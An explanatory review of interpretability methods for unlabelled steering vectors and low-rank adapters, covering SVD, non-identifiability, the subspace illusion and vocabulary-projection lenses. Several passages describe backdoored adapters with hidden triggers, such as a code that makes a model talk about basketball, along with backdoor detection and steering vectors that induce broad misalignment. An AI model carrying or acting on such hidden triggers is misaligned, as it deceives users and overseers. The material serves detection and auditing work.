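# Working out what an unlabelled steering vector or low-rank weight change does

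## What is an unlabelled intervention, and what counts as knowing its purpose?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are large matrices of numbers, and its activations, which are the vectors those matrices produce as the model runs. Two ways to alter a trained model with little compute are to add a vector to its activations on every run and to add a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Either change is an intervention. It is unlabelled when the person holding it has the numbers but no description of what they do and no access to the data used to produce them. Working out its purpose from the numbers is a practical problem for anyone who downloads a stranger's modification, and for researchers whose own tools produce thousands of vectors.

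### The residual stream and steering vectors

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so the vector at each position is a running total of what the layers have contributed. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in this way. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by its unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

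Steering means adding something to the stream partway through:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at some layer and position, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this additive form as its basic setting. A direction is $v$ without regard to its length, since doubling $v$ and halving $\alpha$ leaves the intervention unchanged. The sign still matters, because $-v$ pushes the stream the opposite way.

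If someone adds $v$ after the last layer, the scores become $W_U h + \alpha W_U v$, so each token's score moves by a fixed amount whatever the text was (ignoring a rescaling step that most models apply just before computing the scores). If they add the same vector halfway up the stack, the remaining layers process the altered stream. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect then depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. Knowing $v$ is therefore not enough to determine how the output will change.

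People usually make a steering vector by averaging a model's activations on each of two groups of examples, such as polite and rude replies, and subtracting one average from the other. The contrast between the groups then serves as the vector's label. Someone who receives the vector without a record of how it was made doesn't have that label.

### Low-rank weight changes

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes a weight matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, write the change as $sBA$, with a scaling factor $s$ that can be absorbed into $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full $\Delta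 W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter has 131,072.

Rank 1 is the easiest case to see through. Take

$$A = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8), \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\\4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = BA = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1.8&0&2.4\\2.4&0&3.2\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $x = (1, 5, 1)$, the product $Ax$ is $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$, so the adapter adds $1.4B = (0, 4.2, 5.6)$ to the output. The input $(4, 5, -3)$ is larger, but $Ax$ is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, so the adapter adds nothing. For $(-1, 5, -1)$, it adds $(0, -4.2, -5.6)$. So $A$ is the read direction, which determines whether and how strongly the adapter changes the output, and $B$ gives the write direction, the only line along which the adapter can move the output.

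Some matrices do not send their output straight into the residual stream. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) computed the residual-stream write direction of rank-1 adapters by multiplying the output factor by the layer's down-projection, the matrix that leads back to the stream.

At higher ranks the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$ are no longer a good guide, because many different pairs of factors give the same product. The singular value decomposition is the standard way around this. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

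$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 b_1 a_1^\top + \sigma_2 b_2 a_2^\top + \dots$$

where the read directions $a_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the write directions $b_i$ likewise, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give each piece's strength in descending order. In the example there is one piece, with $\sigma_1 = 5$, $a_1 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $b_1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The decomposition also says how hard an adapter responds to a given input:

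$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 (a_i \cdot x)^2$$

A low-rank weight change has no effect on an input perpendicular to all of its read directions. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, use this fact to search for prompts that an image-model adapter responds to, without generating an image for each one.

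Rank counts the pieces but ignores their sizes. Stable rank accounts for size by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. A change with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 and stable rank $103/100 = 1.03$. *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (2025) notes that stable rank never exceeds the rank and changes little when the matrix changes slightly. Real adapters seem to be lopsided in roughly this way. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, used a statistical test rather than stable rank to count the directions that stand out from noise in 26 public adapters, and usually found far fewer than the nominal rank. The training algorithm may be part of the reason. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) found that the common optimiser AdamW makes updates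 of nearly full rank but low stable rank in a rank-128 adapter on the small model GPT-2.

The largest direction in a weight change is not necessarily the most important, so reading only that one is not enough. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined a model with a hidden trigger phrase. A direction that cleanly separated prompts containing the phrase from prompts without it was only the twelfth largest in its matrix.

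A low-rank weight change can also involve thousands of directions. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, surveyed 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven linear projections in a transformer block. In a model with 32 blocks, a rank-16 adapter that does this alters 224 matrices and has 3,584 pairs of read and write directions.

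### How they come to have no label

Shared adapters are the largest source. Liu and colleagues count hundreds of thousands of LoRAs on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. They could get the adapters but not the datasets used to train them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face declare a training dataset in their metadata. Estimates of how many models lack even a model card, the page meant to describe the model, range from about a third in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) to over 60% in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) notes that the cards that do exist are often incomplete.

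A label can also be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly chosen public LoRAs belonged to its listed base model and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5% passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% did not match their listed base model. One LoRA offered as a "code" adapter for Llama 3.1 was so close to zero that running it was indistinguishable from running the plain model.

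Other directions never had a label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, drawn from a dictionary that may hold over a hundred thousand. Nobody specifies what each direction should mean, so these directions, called SAE features, start out unlabelled. Unlabelled directions can also come from weight differences. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract a base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and keep the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer, which makes 1,280 for a 32-layer model. From directions like these, they worked out that the makers of popular open models had trained for emoji use and for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, neither of which appeared to be documented.

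### Four things "purpose" can mean

An investigator who explains an unlabelled intervention may be answering any of four questions: what activates the direction, what it makes the model do, what its maker intended, or what data it came from. People often confuse these questions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues remark, for example, that the usual description of a steering vector's effect is really a description of the data used to build it.

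An adapter from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how the four differ. It is a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. If the user's message begins "Your SEP code is 432", the model works the NBA, the American basketball league, into its reply. For example, when a message with that code asks whether language models are smart, the model compares them to star players and mentions LeBron James. With a different code or no code, it answers normally.

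The adapter's trigger is a numeric code unrelated to sport, and its payload, the behaviour it produces, is talking about basketball. Its makers weren't interested in codes or basketball. They built this adapter and 4,759 others as model organisms, models with a deliberately planted behaviour, so that they could grade a method for finding such behaviours. The training data came from a language model role-playing someone fond of the topic. The adapters tend to under-trigger, so their actual behaviour doesn't quite match what was intended, and a single question with the right code often fails to bring the topic out fully.

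A correct account of the data used to make a steering vector can give little warning of the vector's effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes steering vectors built from the difference between a narrowly fine-tuned model and its base. Adding these vectors back during a run produced misaligned behaviour in broad domains, well beyond the narrow training data.

Intention is the hardest of the four to establish, because nothing in a matrix marks one change as wanted and another as a side effect. Qiu and colleagues try to identify the concept that an adapter's creator meant to teach, rather than related concepts that training also disturbed. They assume that the intended concept shows up more strongly in the leading read directions, because every training example reinforces it. That is plausible for an adapter trained on pictures of one person, but less obviously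 right for a backdoor (a behaviour hidden behind a trigger), whose maker may have mixed a few poisoned examples into a large ordinary dataset.

### What the investigator holds

Someone who has only the vector can do little more than measure its length and compare it with other vectors from the same model. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix requires that part of the model, and finding texts that activate the vector or testing its effect requires running the model. Most methods called "vector alone" therefore also require the model and knowledge of which layer the vector belongs to.

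A method's dependence on access to the model can be easy to miss. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ask what one can write "given only a residual stream direction", and their trained reader takes only a direction as input. But the reader began as a copy of the model under study, and its training rewarded it for text that produced matching activations in that model, so building it required full access. *W2T* (2026) is a purer case of working from the intervention alone, because it infers what an adapter does directly from the adapter's weights.

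An investigator may also need the base model to isolate a weight change. If an adapter comes as separate $A$ and $B$ files, the investigator can compute $\Delta W$ directly from them. If the maker has merged it into the model, the investigator has only $W + \Delta W$ and must subtract $W$. Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting $W$, and their detection results ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others.

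An investigator who has both models can also run them side by side. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when given a one-page summary of the weight change, but flagged 41 of the 48 when given a comparison of outputs. The summary did worse partly because its table of answer tokens covered a part of the network that these adapters did not change.

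### Stating the problem and scoring the answers

Goel and colleagues formalize the problem for weight changes as WeightDiffQA. The input is a language model $M$, a fine-tuned version $M'$ and a question $q$ in ordinary language about how they differ. The output is an answer in ordinary language. Understanding a weight change then means answering such questions correctly, and understanding it comprehensively means being able to answer any of them. The four senses of purpose correspond to four choices of $q$. For example, "What topic were you trained on?" is about the data, and "What phrase sets this off?" is about activation.

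Interpretability research often has no way to tell whether an interpretation is right. With this form, a researcher can choose the answer first, train an $M'$ to fit it, and then check whether a method recovers it. However, these planted changes are simpler than real ones. In their own experiments, Goel and colleagues ask one fixed question per setting, and a single answer can cover the whole content of each adapter.

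There are two common ways to decide whether an answer is correct. One is forced-choice identification, in which a judge (now usually another language model) sees a method's output and tries to pick the true concept from a short list. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use ten candidates for their steering vectors, so blind guessing scores 10%. The test is harder when the other nine candidates are similar to the true concept. An output that conveys only "team sports" is enough to pick basketball from a list that otherwise holds unrelated concepts such as violins and tax law, but not if the list includes hockey. The test also gives the judge a list of candidates, which an investigator with an unlabelled adapter does not have.

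In free naming, the method has to produce the concept itself, without a list to choose from. This is much closer to the real situation and much harder to grade. Goel and colleagues have a judge rate each guess against the true topic on a five-point scale. For concepts that a passage implies without stating, De Schamphelaere and colleagues use a cruder rule, under which a method scores if the target word appears in any of eight outputs. This rule may give no credit for "combat" when the answer is "war", yet a method can score even if its other seven outputs are wrong. They also ask a judge whether the outputs name the target, ask again with another item's target, and subtract the second score from the first. This corrects for a judge that tends to say yes.

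Both kinds of test need an answer key, and the choice of key determines which sense of purpose is graded. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built each vector in one set by taking the difference between the average activations on 48 texts that express a concept and on 48 that don't. The answer key is the concept in those texts, so a method is graded on whether it recovers what the data expressed. When the judge was instead shown the steered model's output, it failed to pick out that concept for about one vector in seven. For those vectors, a method could get full marks for naming a concept that an observer of the steered model would not have recognised.

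## Does a vector determine a single purpose?

Naming the purpose of a steering vector makes sense only if the vector has one. In practice, many different vectors can share one effect, so the effect does not identify the vector, and one vector can have several effects depending on where and how someone uses it. How much these problems matter depends on whether the investigator wants to know what the vector does or what the model itself represents.

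### Different vectors, same effect

Let $F$ be everything the model computes after the layer where someone adds the vector, so that $F$ turns the residual stream $h$ into a score for each token. For a small push,

$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each token's score changes along each coordinate of the stream. If $Jn = 0$ for some vector $n$, then $J(v + n) = Jv$, so to first order $v$ and $v + n$ change the scores equally. The vectors that $J$ sends to zero form its null space. If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as $v$. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable when different values of it lead to the same observations.

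A three-dimensional stream is enough to see it. Let the two rows of $J$ be the scores of "please" and "thanks", and suppose no direction affects any other token:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad n = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jn = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $v = (1, 1, 0)$ raises both scores by 1. Subtracting $n$ gives $(0, 0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $v$ and also raises both scores by 1. Subtracting $n$ again gives $(-1, -1, 2)$, which has the same effect once more, although its cosine similarity with $v$ is $-0.58$. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, $-1$ for opposite.)

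In a real model $J$ changes with the prompt, so $n$ would have to lie in the null space at every prompt. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) define a stricter "behavioral null-space" as the set of vectors that leave the output unchanged when added to any activation in a chosen set. This definition avoids the small-push approximation. It isn't obvious that real models have such vectors. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found no direction in the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that has no effect on any later component. Directions with very little effect may well be common, though.

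Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space makes up about 94% of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These estimates are unreliable because they are based on how activations vary over 200 prompts, and steering along a direction with little variation may still change the output. Also, if each prompt supplies one activation vector, 200 prompts can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most of the space would appear to be null space regardless of how the model uses it.

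Their behavioural experiments are more direct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they built a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and applied it at the middle layer of each model. They then added a random vector perpendicular to it and used classifiers to measure the trait in the outputs with and without the addition. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. With 50 random vectors, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and sentiment exceeded 0.2 in both models. In another test across different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

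The random vectors in these tests did not come from the null space, and they had length one, so adding them barely turned $v$ if it was much longer than that. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as $v$ and compared the raw token scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. They stress that, across Qwen's five traits, this second shift was only 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the shift from replacing $v$ with a random vector. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length changes the stream $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as adding one does, which alone gives a ratio of about 0.71. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so some perpendicular directions do seem to matter less there. On this evidence, different vectors can have equivalent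 effects as measured by a formality classifier and still produce quite different token scores.

### More than 800 perpendicular vectors for one behaviour

A deliberate search gives stronger evidence than random additions. In 2024 Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, working under Alex Turner, started from a vector that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. He used gradient descent to find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced similar activations at layer 16. He then repeated the search, each time requiring the new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code. For example, when the model was steered with one of them and asked how to build a bomb, it wrote a Python class called "Bomb".

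The new vectors had to be longer. The original had length 7 and the others about 20, and when he shortened some of them to 7 they stopped working. First-order algebra predicts something like this. Suppose $m$ perpendicular vectors of length $L$ all contain the same effective part $r$ and differ only in parts that the model ignores. The squared cosines between $r$ and a set of perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1, so

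$$m\,\frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{L^2} \le 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L \ge \sqrt{m}\,\lVert r \rVert$$

For 800 vectors, the cosine with $r$ can be at most 0.035. Two random directions in this model's 2,048-dimensional stream typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.022, so each vector could look almost unrelated to $r$, the part that produces the effect.

This account is incomplete. Averaging the vectors preserves $r$, so under a linear model the plain average should still produce code. Instead, the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal, and averages produced code only after being rescaled to roughly the length of the individual vectors. The layers in between are nonlinear and can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs. It is also unclear whether the model ever uses most of these directions when it writes code without a steering vector.

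### The limits of cosine similarity

Goldman-Wetzler's result shows that an investigator can't reliably label an unknown vector by borrowing the name of the closest one in a library of known vectors. If the library contained his original coding vector, his other coding vectors would all have a cosine of zero with it, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that they had nothing to do with code.

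Two vectors can also have a high cosine similarity but different effects. In the three-dimensional example, $n$ has a cosine of 0.82 with $v$ but no effect. This can happen because cosine similarity weights every coordinate of the stream equally, while the model does not. Comparing $Jv$ with $Jw$, or the activations that the two vectors produce several layers later, comes closer to comparing their effects, but it requires the model.

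A high cosine is still worth noticing, because it rarely arises by chance in thousands of dimensions. It suggests that two vectors have a common origin, or at least share much of their content. A low cosine is very weak evidence that their effects differ. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared vectors from two extraction methods and found cosines from $-0.54$ to $0.32$, yet the trait scores of the steered outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. (Two vectors that both did very little would also give small differences.)

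### One vector, several effects

The same vector can have a different effect at another layer or on another prompt, because $J$ depends on both. For instance, if a token's score were $h_1 h_2$, increasing $h_1$ would raise the score when $h_2$ is positive and lower it when $h_2$ is negative.

Strength and sign also matter, because the first-order formula holds only for small pushes. For example, if a score equals $h + h^2$ and $h$ starts at $0$, a push of $0.1$ changes the score by $0.11$ and a push of $-0.1$ changes it by $-0.09$, which is close to the expected reversal. But pushes of $2$ and $-2$ both raise the score, by 6 and 2 respectively. So an investigator who knows what $v$ does can't assume that $-v$ does the opposite. A usable label has to include the layer, the strength, the sign and the kind of prompt.

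### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why one vector works on some prompts and fails on others. Much work on steering assumes that each concept has a direction and that independent concepts can have perpendicular directions, so that steering along one doesn't affect the others. But a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions can't be perpendicular.

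For a given prompt, let $v_d$ be the difference between an activation that would express the target concept and the activation the prompt produces. Gao and colleagues treat $v_d$ as the axis of a cylinder. They assume it is a sum of contributions from many concepts, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel because the contributions add up to $v_d$, which lies on the axis.

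An ordinary steering vector comes from many examples, so it will not line up exactly with the axis for any one prompt. Its off-axis part falls largely in the "normal plane", a two-dimensional summary of the directions perpendicular to that axis. The angle of this part in the plane determines whether it reinforces the target concept, as it does in the "sensitive sectors", or strengthens competing concepts.

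$v_d$ doesn't always determine the angle of the helpful sector. Suppose $v_d = (2, 0)$ and the steering vector is $(2, 0.5)$. If the target concept contributes $(1, 1)$ to $v_d$ and all the others together contribute $(1, -1)$, the off-axis part of the steering vector, $(0, 0.5)$, leans toward the target and helps. Swapping the two contributions leaves $v_d$ unchanged, but the same off-axis part now hinders. No rule that uses only $v_d$ and the steering vector can therefore get both cases right. The part along $v_d$ pushes toward the concept in both cases, so only the sign of the off-axis contribution remains unknown.

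Unlike the example above, Gao and colleagues' proof lets the combined perpendicular component of the other concepts be larger or smaller than the target's, which seems to conflict with their requirement that the two cancel. The example keeps the cancellation and assumes only that the observer doesn't know the target concept's direction.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. If $v_d$ determined how a prompt responds to steering, prompts with similar difference vectors should show the concept at similar steering strengths. In Gemma the correlation was $-0.034$, indistinguishable from zero. Shrinking the off-axis part of the steering vector made the concept appear later but kept the output coherent for longer, as the hypothesis predicts. Other nonlinear accounts could also explain why similar difference vectors fail to predict the response,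 and Gao and colleagues describe the cylinder as a conceptual framework that nobody can verify directly. The uncertainty is about predicting a vector's effect on a prompt, which someone who can run the model on that prompt can observe directly.

### The subspace illusion

A vector can change behaviour reliably through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this for subspace activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies the part of the first run's activation that lies along a chosen direction into the second run. If the second run's output switches to match the first prompt, that does not prove that the model stores the relevant feature along that direction.

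Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The input therefore reaches the output only through the third value. They call the first value disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and the second dormant, because it could influence the output but is always zero.

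Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the signal. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the dormant value, which then changes the output.

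They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something from the other. If John is giving something and the other person is Mary, the model should supply "Mary". Patching one direction inside the layer 8 MLP (a block that processes each position separately) reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased this preference. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable removal.

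Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, so a disconnected part of the vector has no effect and a dormant part can produce the entire effect. A rank-1 weight change is closer to patching, because its read direction can pick up a signal the model wasn't using and its write direction can add that signal to a different part of the activations. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain why rank-1 edits can change a fact even in layers that do not appear to store it. An edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is therefore poor evidence about where the model stored the fact that the tower is in Paris.

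In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations often vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a part in the null space. They apply the removal test to the third hidden value of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the null-space part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

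That number depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues left the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, but patching along a subspace requires a vector of length one. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, as it does for the supposedly illusory direction. Both directions therefore pass the test with rescaling and fail it without, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. They think it is more meaningful in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

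Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift large for a single component and note that three such components could change the answer. Their better evidence is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a direction can work without the layer having learned it.

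The disagreement is mostly about what to call the effect. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Grant and colleagues, who include another of the reply's authors, later found that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range, which they consider harmless for some claims and damaging for others. If an intervention switches on a normally idle pathway, the resulting behaviour is real, but it may mislead anyone trying to explain the unmodified model.

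### What an investigator can still establish

It is still possible to find out what a given vector does in a given model. Once the layer, strength and prompt are fixed, the vector determines the model's output probabilities, even if hundreds of other vectors would produce similar ones. Non-identifiability is an obstacle to reasoning from an effect back to the one vector responsible for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the same distinction, describing the limitation as "representational, not functional".

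Showing that a model represents politeness along $v$ therefore requires evidence beyond polite output: the model's own activations should vary along $v$ when politeness varies, and later components should respond to that variation. Makelov and colleagues had such evidence for their residual-stream direction, which separated the two sentence types and had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the relevant attention heads were most sensitive. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, through which all the information at a position has to pass, and checking them with more than the final output.

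Behaviour is also weak evidence of a vector's origin, because different training data could produce different vectors with the same effect. The entries of $v$ may preserve some information about its origin that isn't evident from behaviour, since a part of $v$ that barely affects the output can still reflect the texts it was built from.

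## What do the words a vector points toward reveal?

Vocabulary projection takes less computation than other ways of reading an unlabelled vector. The investigator passes the vector through the model's last step, which turns the residual stream into token scores, and reads the highest-scoring tokens. This requires one matrix multiplication and no prompts. A list that begins "sorry", "cannot", "unable" suggests that the vector is meant to produce refusals. How reliable that reading is depends mostly on how much of the vector's effect goes straight to the output rather than through the layers in between.

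### A worked projection

Most current models normalise the residual stream just before computing token scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the usual form as

$$N(z) = \frac{\Gamma z}{r(z)}$$

where $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates of $z$ and $\Gamma$ multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Take a three-dimensional stream with gains 0.6, 3 and 6, and let $v = (5, 1, -1)$. The root mean square is $\sqrt{27/3} = 3$, so $N(v) = (1, 1, -2)$. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ means taking the dot product of $N(v)$ with each token's row:

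| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score for $v$ | Score for $-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | (1, 1, −1) | 4 | −4 |
| sorry | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | −3 |
| the | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| banana | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| sure | (−1, 0, 2) | −5 | 5 |

The vector favours "cannot" and "sorry". The bottom of the ranking is worth reading too, because it becomes the top for $-v$. Here it is "sure", which makes refusal a better guess than, say, an apologetic tone. (Some older models use a normalisation with a learned offset. The offset keeps its sign when $v$ changes sign, so the reversal is only approximate.)

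The normalisation removes the vector's length, so $v$ and $10v$ get identical scores and the projection doesn't show how strongly to apply the vector. Its gains can also change the order of the tokens. Without them, "sorry" would score about 3.7 and "cannot" about 2.3, and the top two tokens would swap.

A real vocabulary has between about 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, and one of them will rank first even for a random vector. If token vectors pointed in random directions, a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the best match among 128,000 tokens. A top token with a cosine similarity near that level may therefore be a chance match.

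### The direct path and the path through later layers

Suppose someone adds $\alpha v$ to the stream at some middle layer. The final stream then becomes

$$h'_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{final}} + \alpha v + \sum_k \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in what later layer $k$ writes. The term $\alpha v$ is the direct path: it reaches the output untouched, and vocabulary projection describes it well. The sum is the path through later layers, and projection leaves it out entirely.

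In the toy model, ignoring normalisation, the vector $w = (0, 2, 1)$ has direct scores of 3 for "banana", 2 each for "sorry" and "sure", 1 for "cannot" and 0 for "the". Suppose a single layer after the point of injection reads the second coordinate and adds twice its value to the first. The vector then becomes $(4, 2, 1)$, and the scores become 10 for "sorry", 5 for "cannot", 4 for "the", 3 for "banana" and −2 for "sure". An investigator who relied on the direct scores would call this a "banana" vector, but adding it to the model mostly produces "sorry".

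The same omission affects the logit lens, which applies vocabulary projection to the model's own activations. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. *U-Space* (2026) describes the method as implicitly treating all the remaining layers as the identity, as if they passed the stream on unchanged.

### Accounting for later layers: the tuned lens and the J-lens

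According to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer. It replaces $h$ with $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ before the unembedding, with the matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ trained so that the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones.

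For a steering vector, only $A_\ell v$ matters, because the offset cancels when comparing the stream with and without $v$. But the tuned lens learns to predict the output, so it can rely on directions that correlate with an output without causing it. If a direction tends to be active when the model is about to write "Paris", the tuned lens may translate it as "Paris" even though adding it to the stream does not change the output.

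Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 to measure influence instead. It uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which records how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream at position $t'$. The average runs over prompts, over positions $t$, and over every $t'$ from $t$ onward, so it includes effects on tokens the model has yet to write. To read a vector, the investigator computes $J_\ell v$ and projects that. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. In the toy model $J_\ell$ would include the later layer's rule, and $w$ would correctly come out as "sorry".

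Because the J-lens averages over prompts, it can miss the effect of a vector that raises a token's score on some prompts and lowers it on others, as in the earlier example of a score equal to $h_1 h_2$. If these changes cancel on average, the J-lens shows nothing, even though the vector changes the output on nearly every prompt.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, showed that the average, $J_\ell$, would be exactly the best linear predictor of the average later output if activations followed a Gaussian distribution. Real activations aren't Gaussian and the later layers aren't linear, but in Qwen3-8B the errors from both shrank as the starting layer approached the output, which would explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence, and that building the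 lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions improved its readings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in the last layers the readings approach the model's own output and become uninformative, so the useful range is somewhere in the middle.

The J-lens has had some suggestive successes on activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that it brought up words such as "reward", "bias", "secretly" and "trick" in two models trained to misbehave. Results on a direction are harder to interpret. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built an "assistant axis" for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They took the model's average activation while answering normally and subtracted its average while playing a character. They then approximated each axis with a combination of a few J-lens token directions.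 The first token chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. When they ranked all tokens instead, nouns related to assistance were at the positive end and Chinese literary terms were at the negative end.

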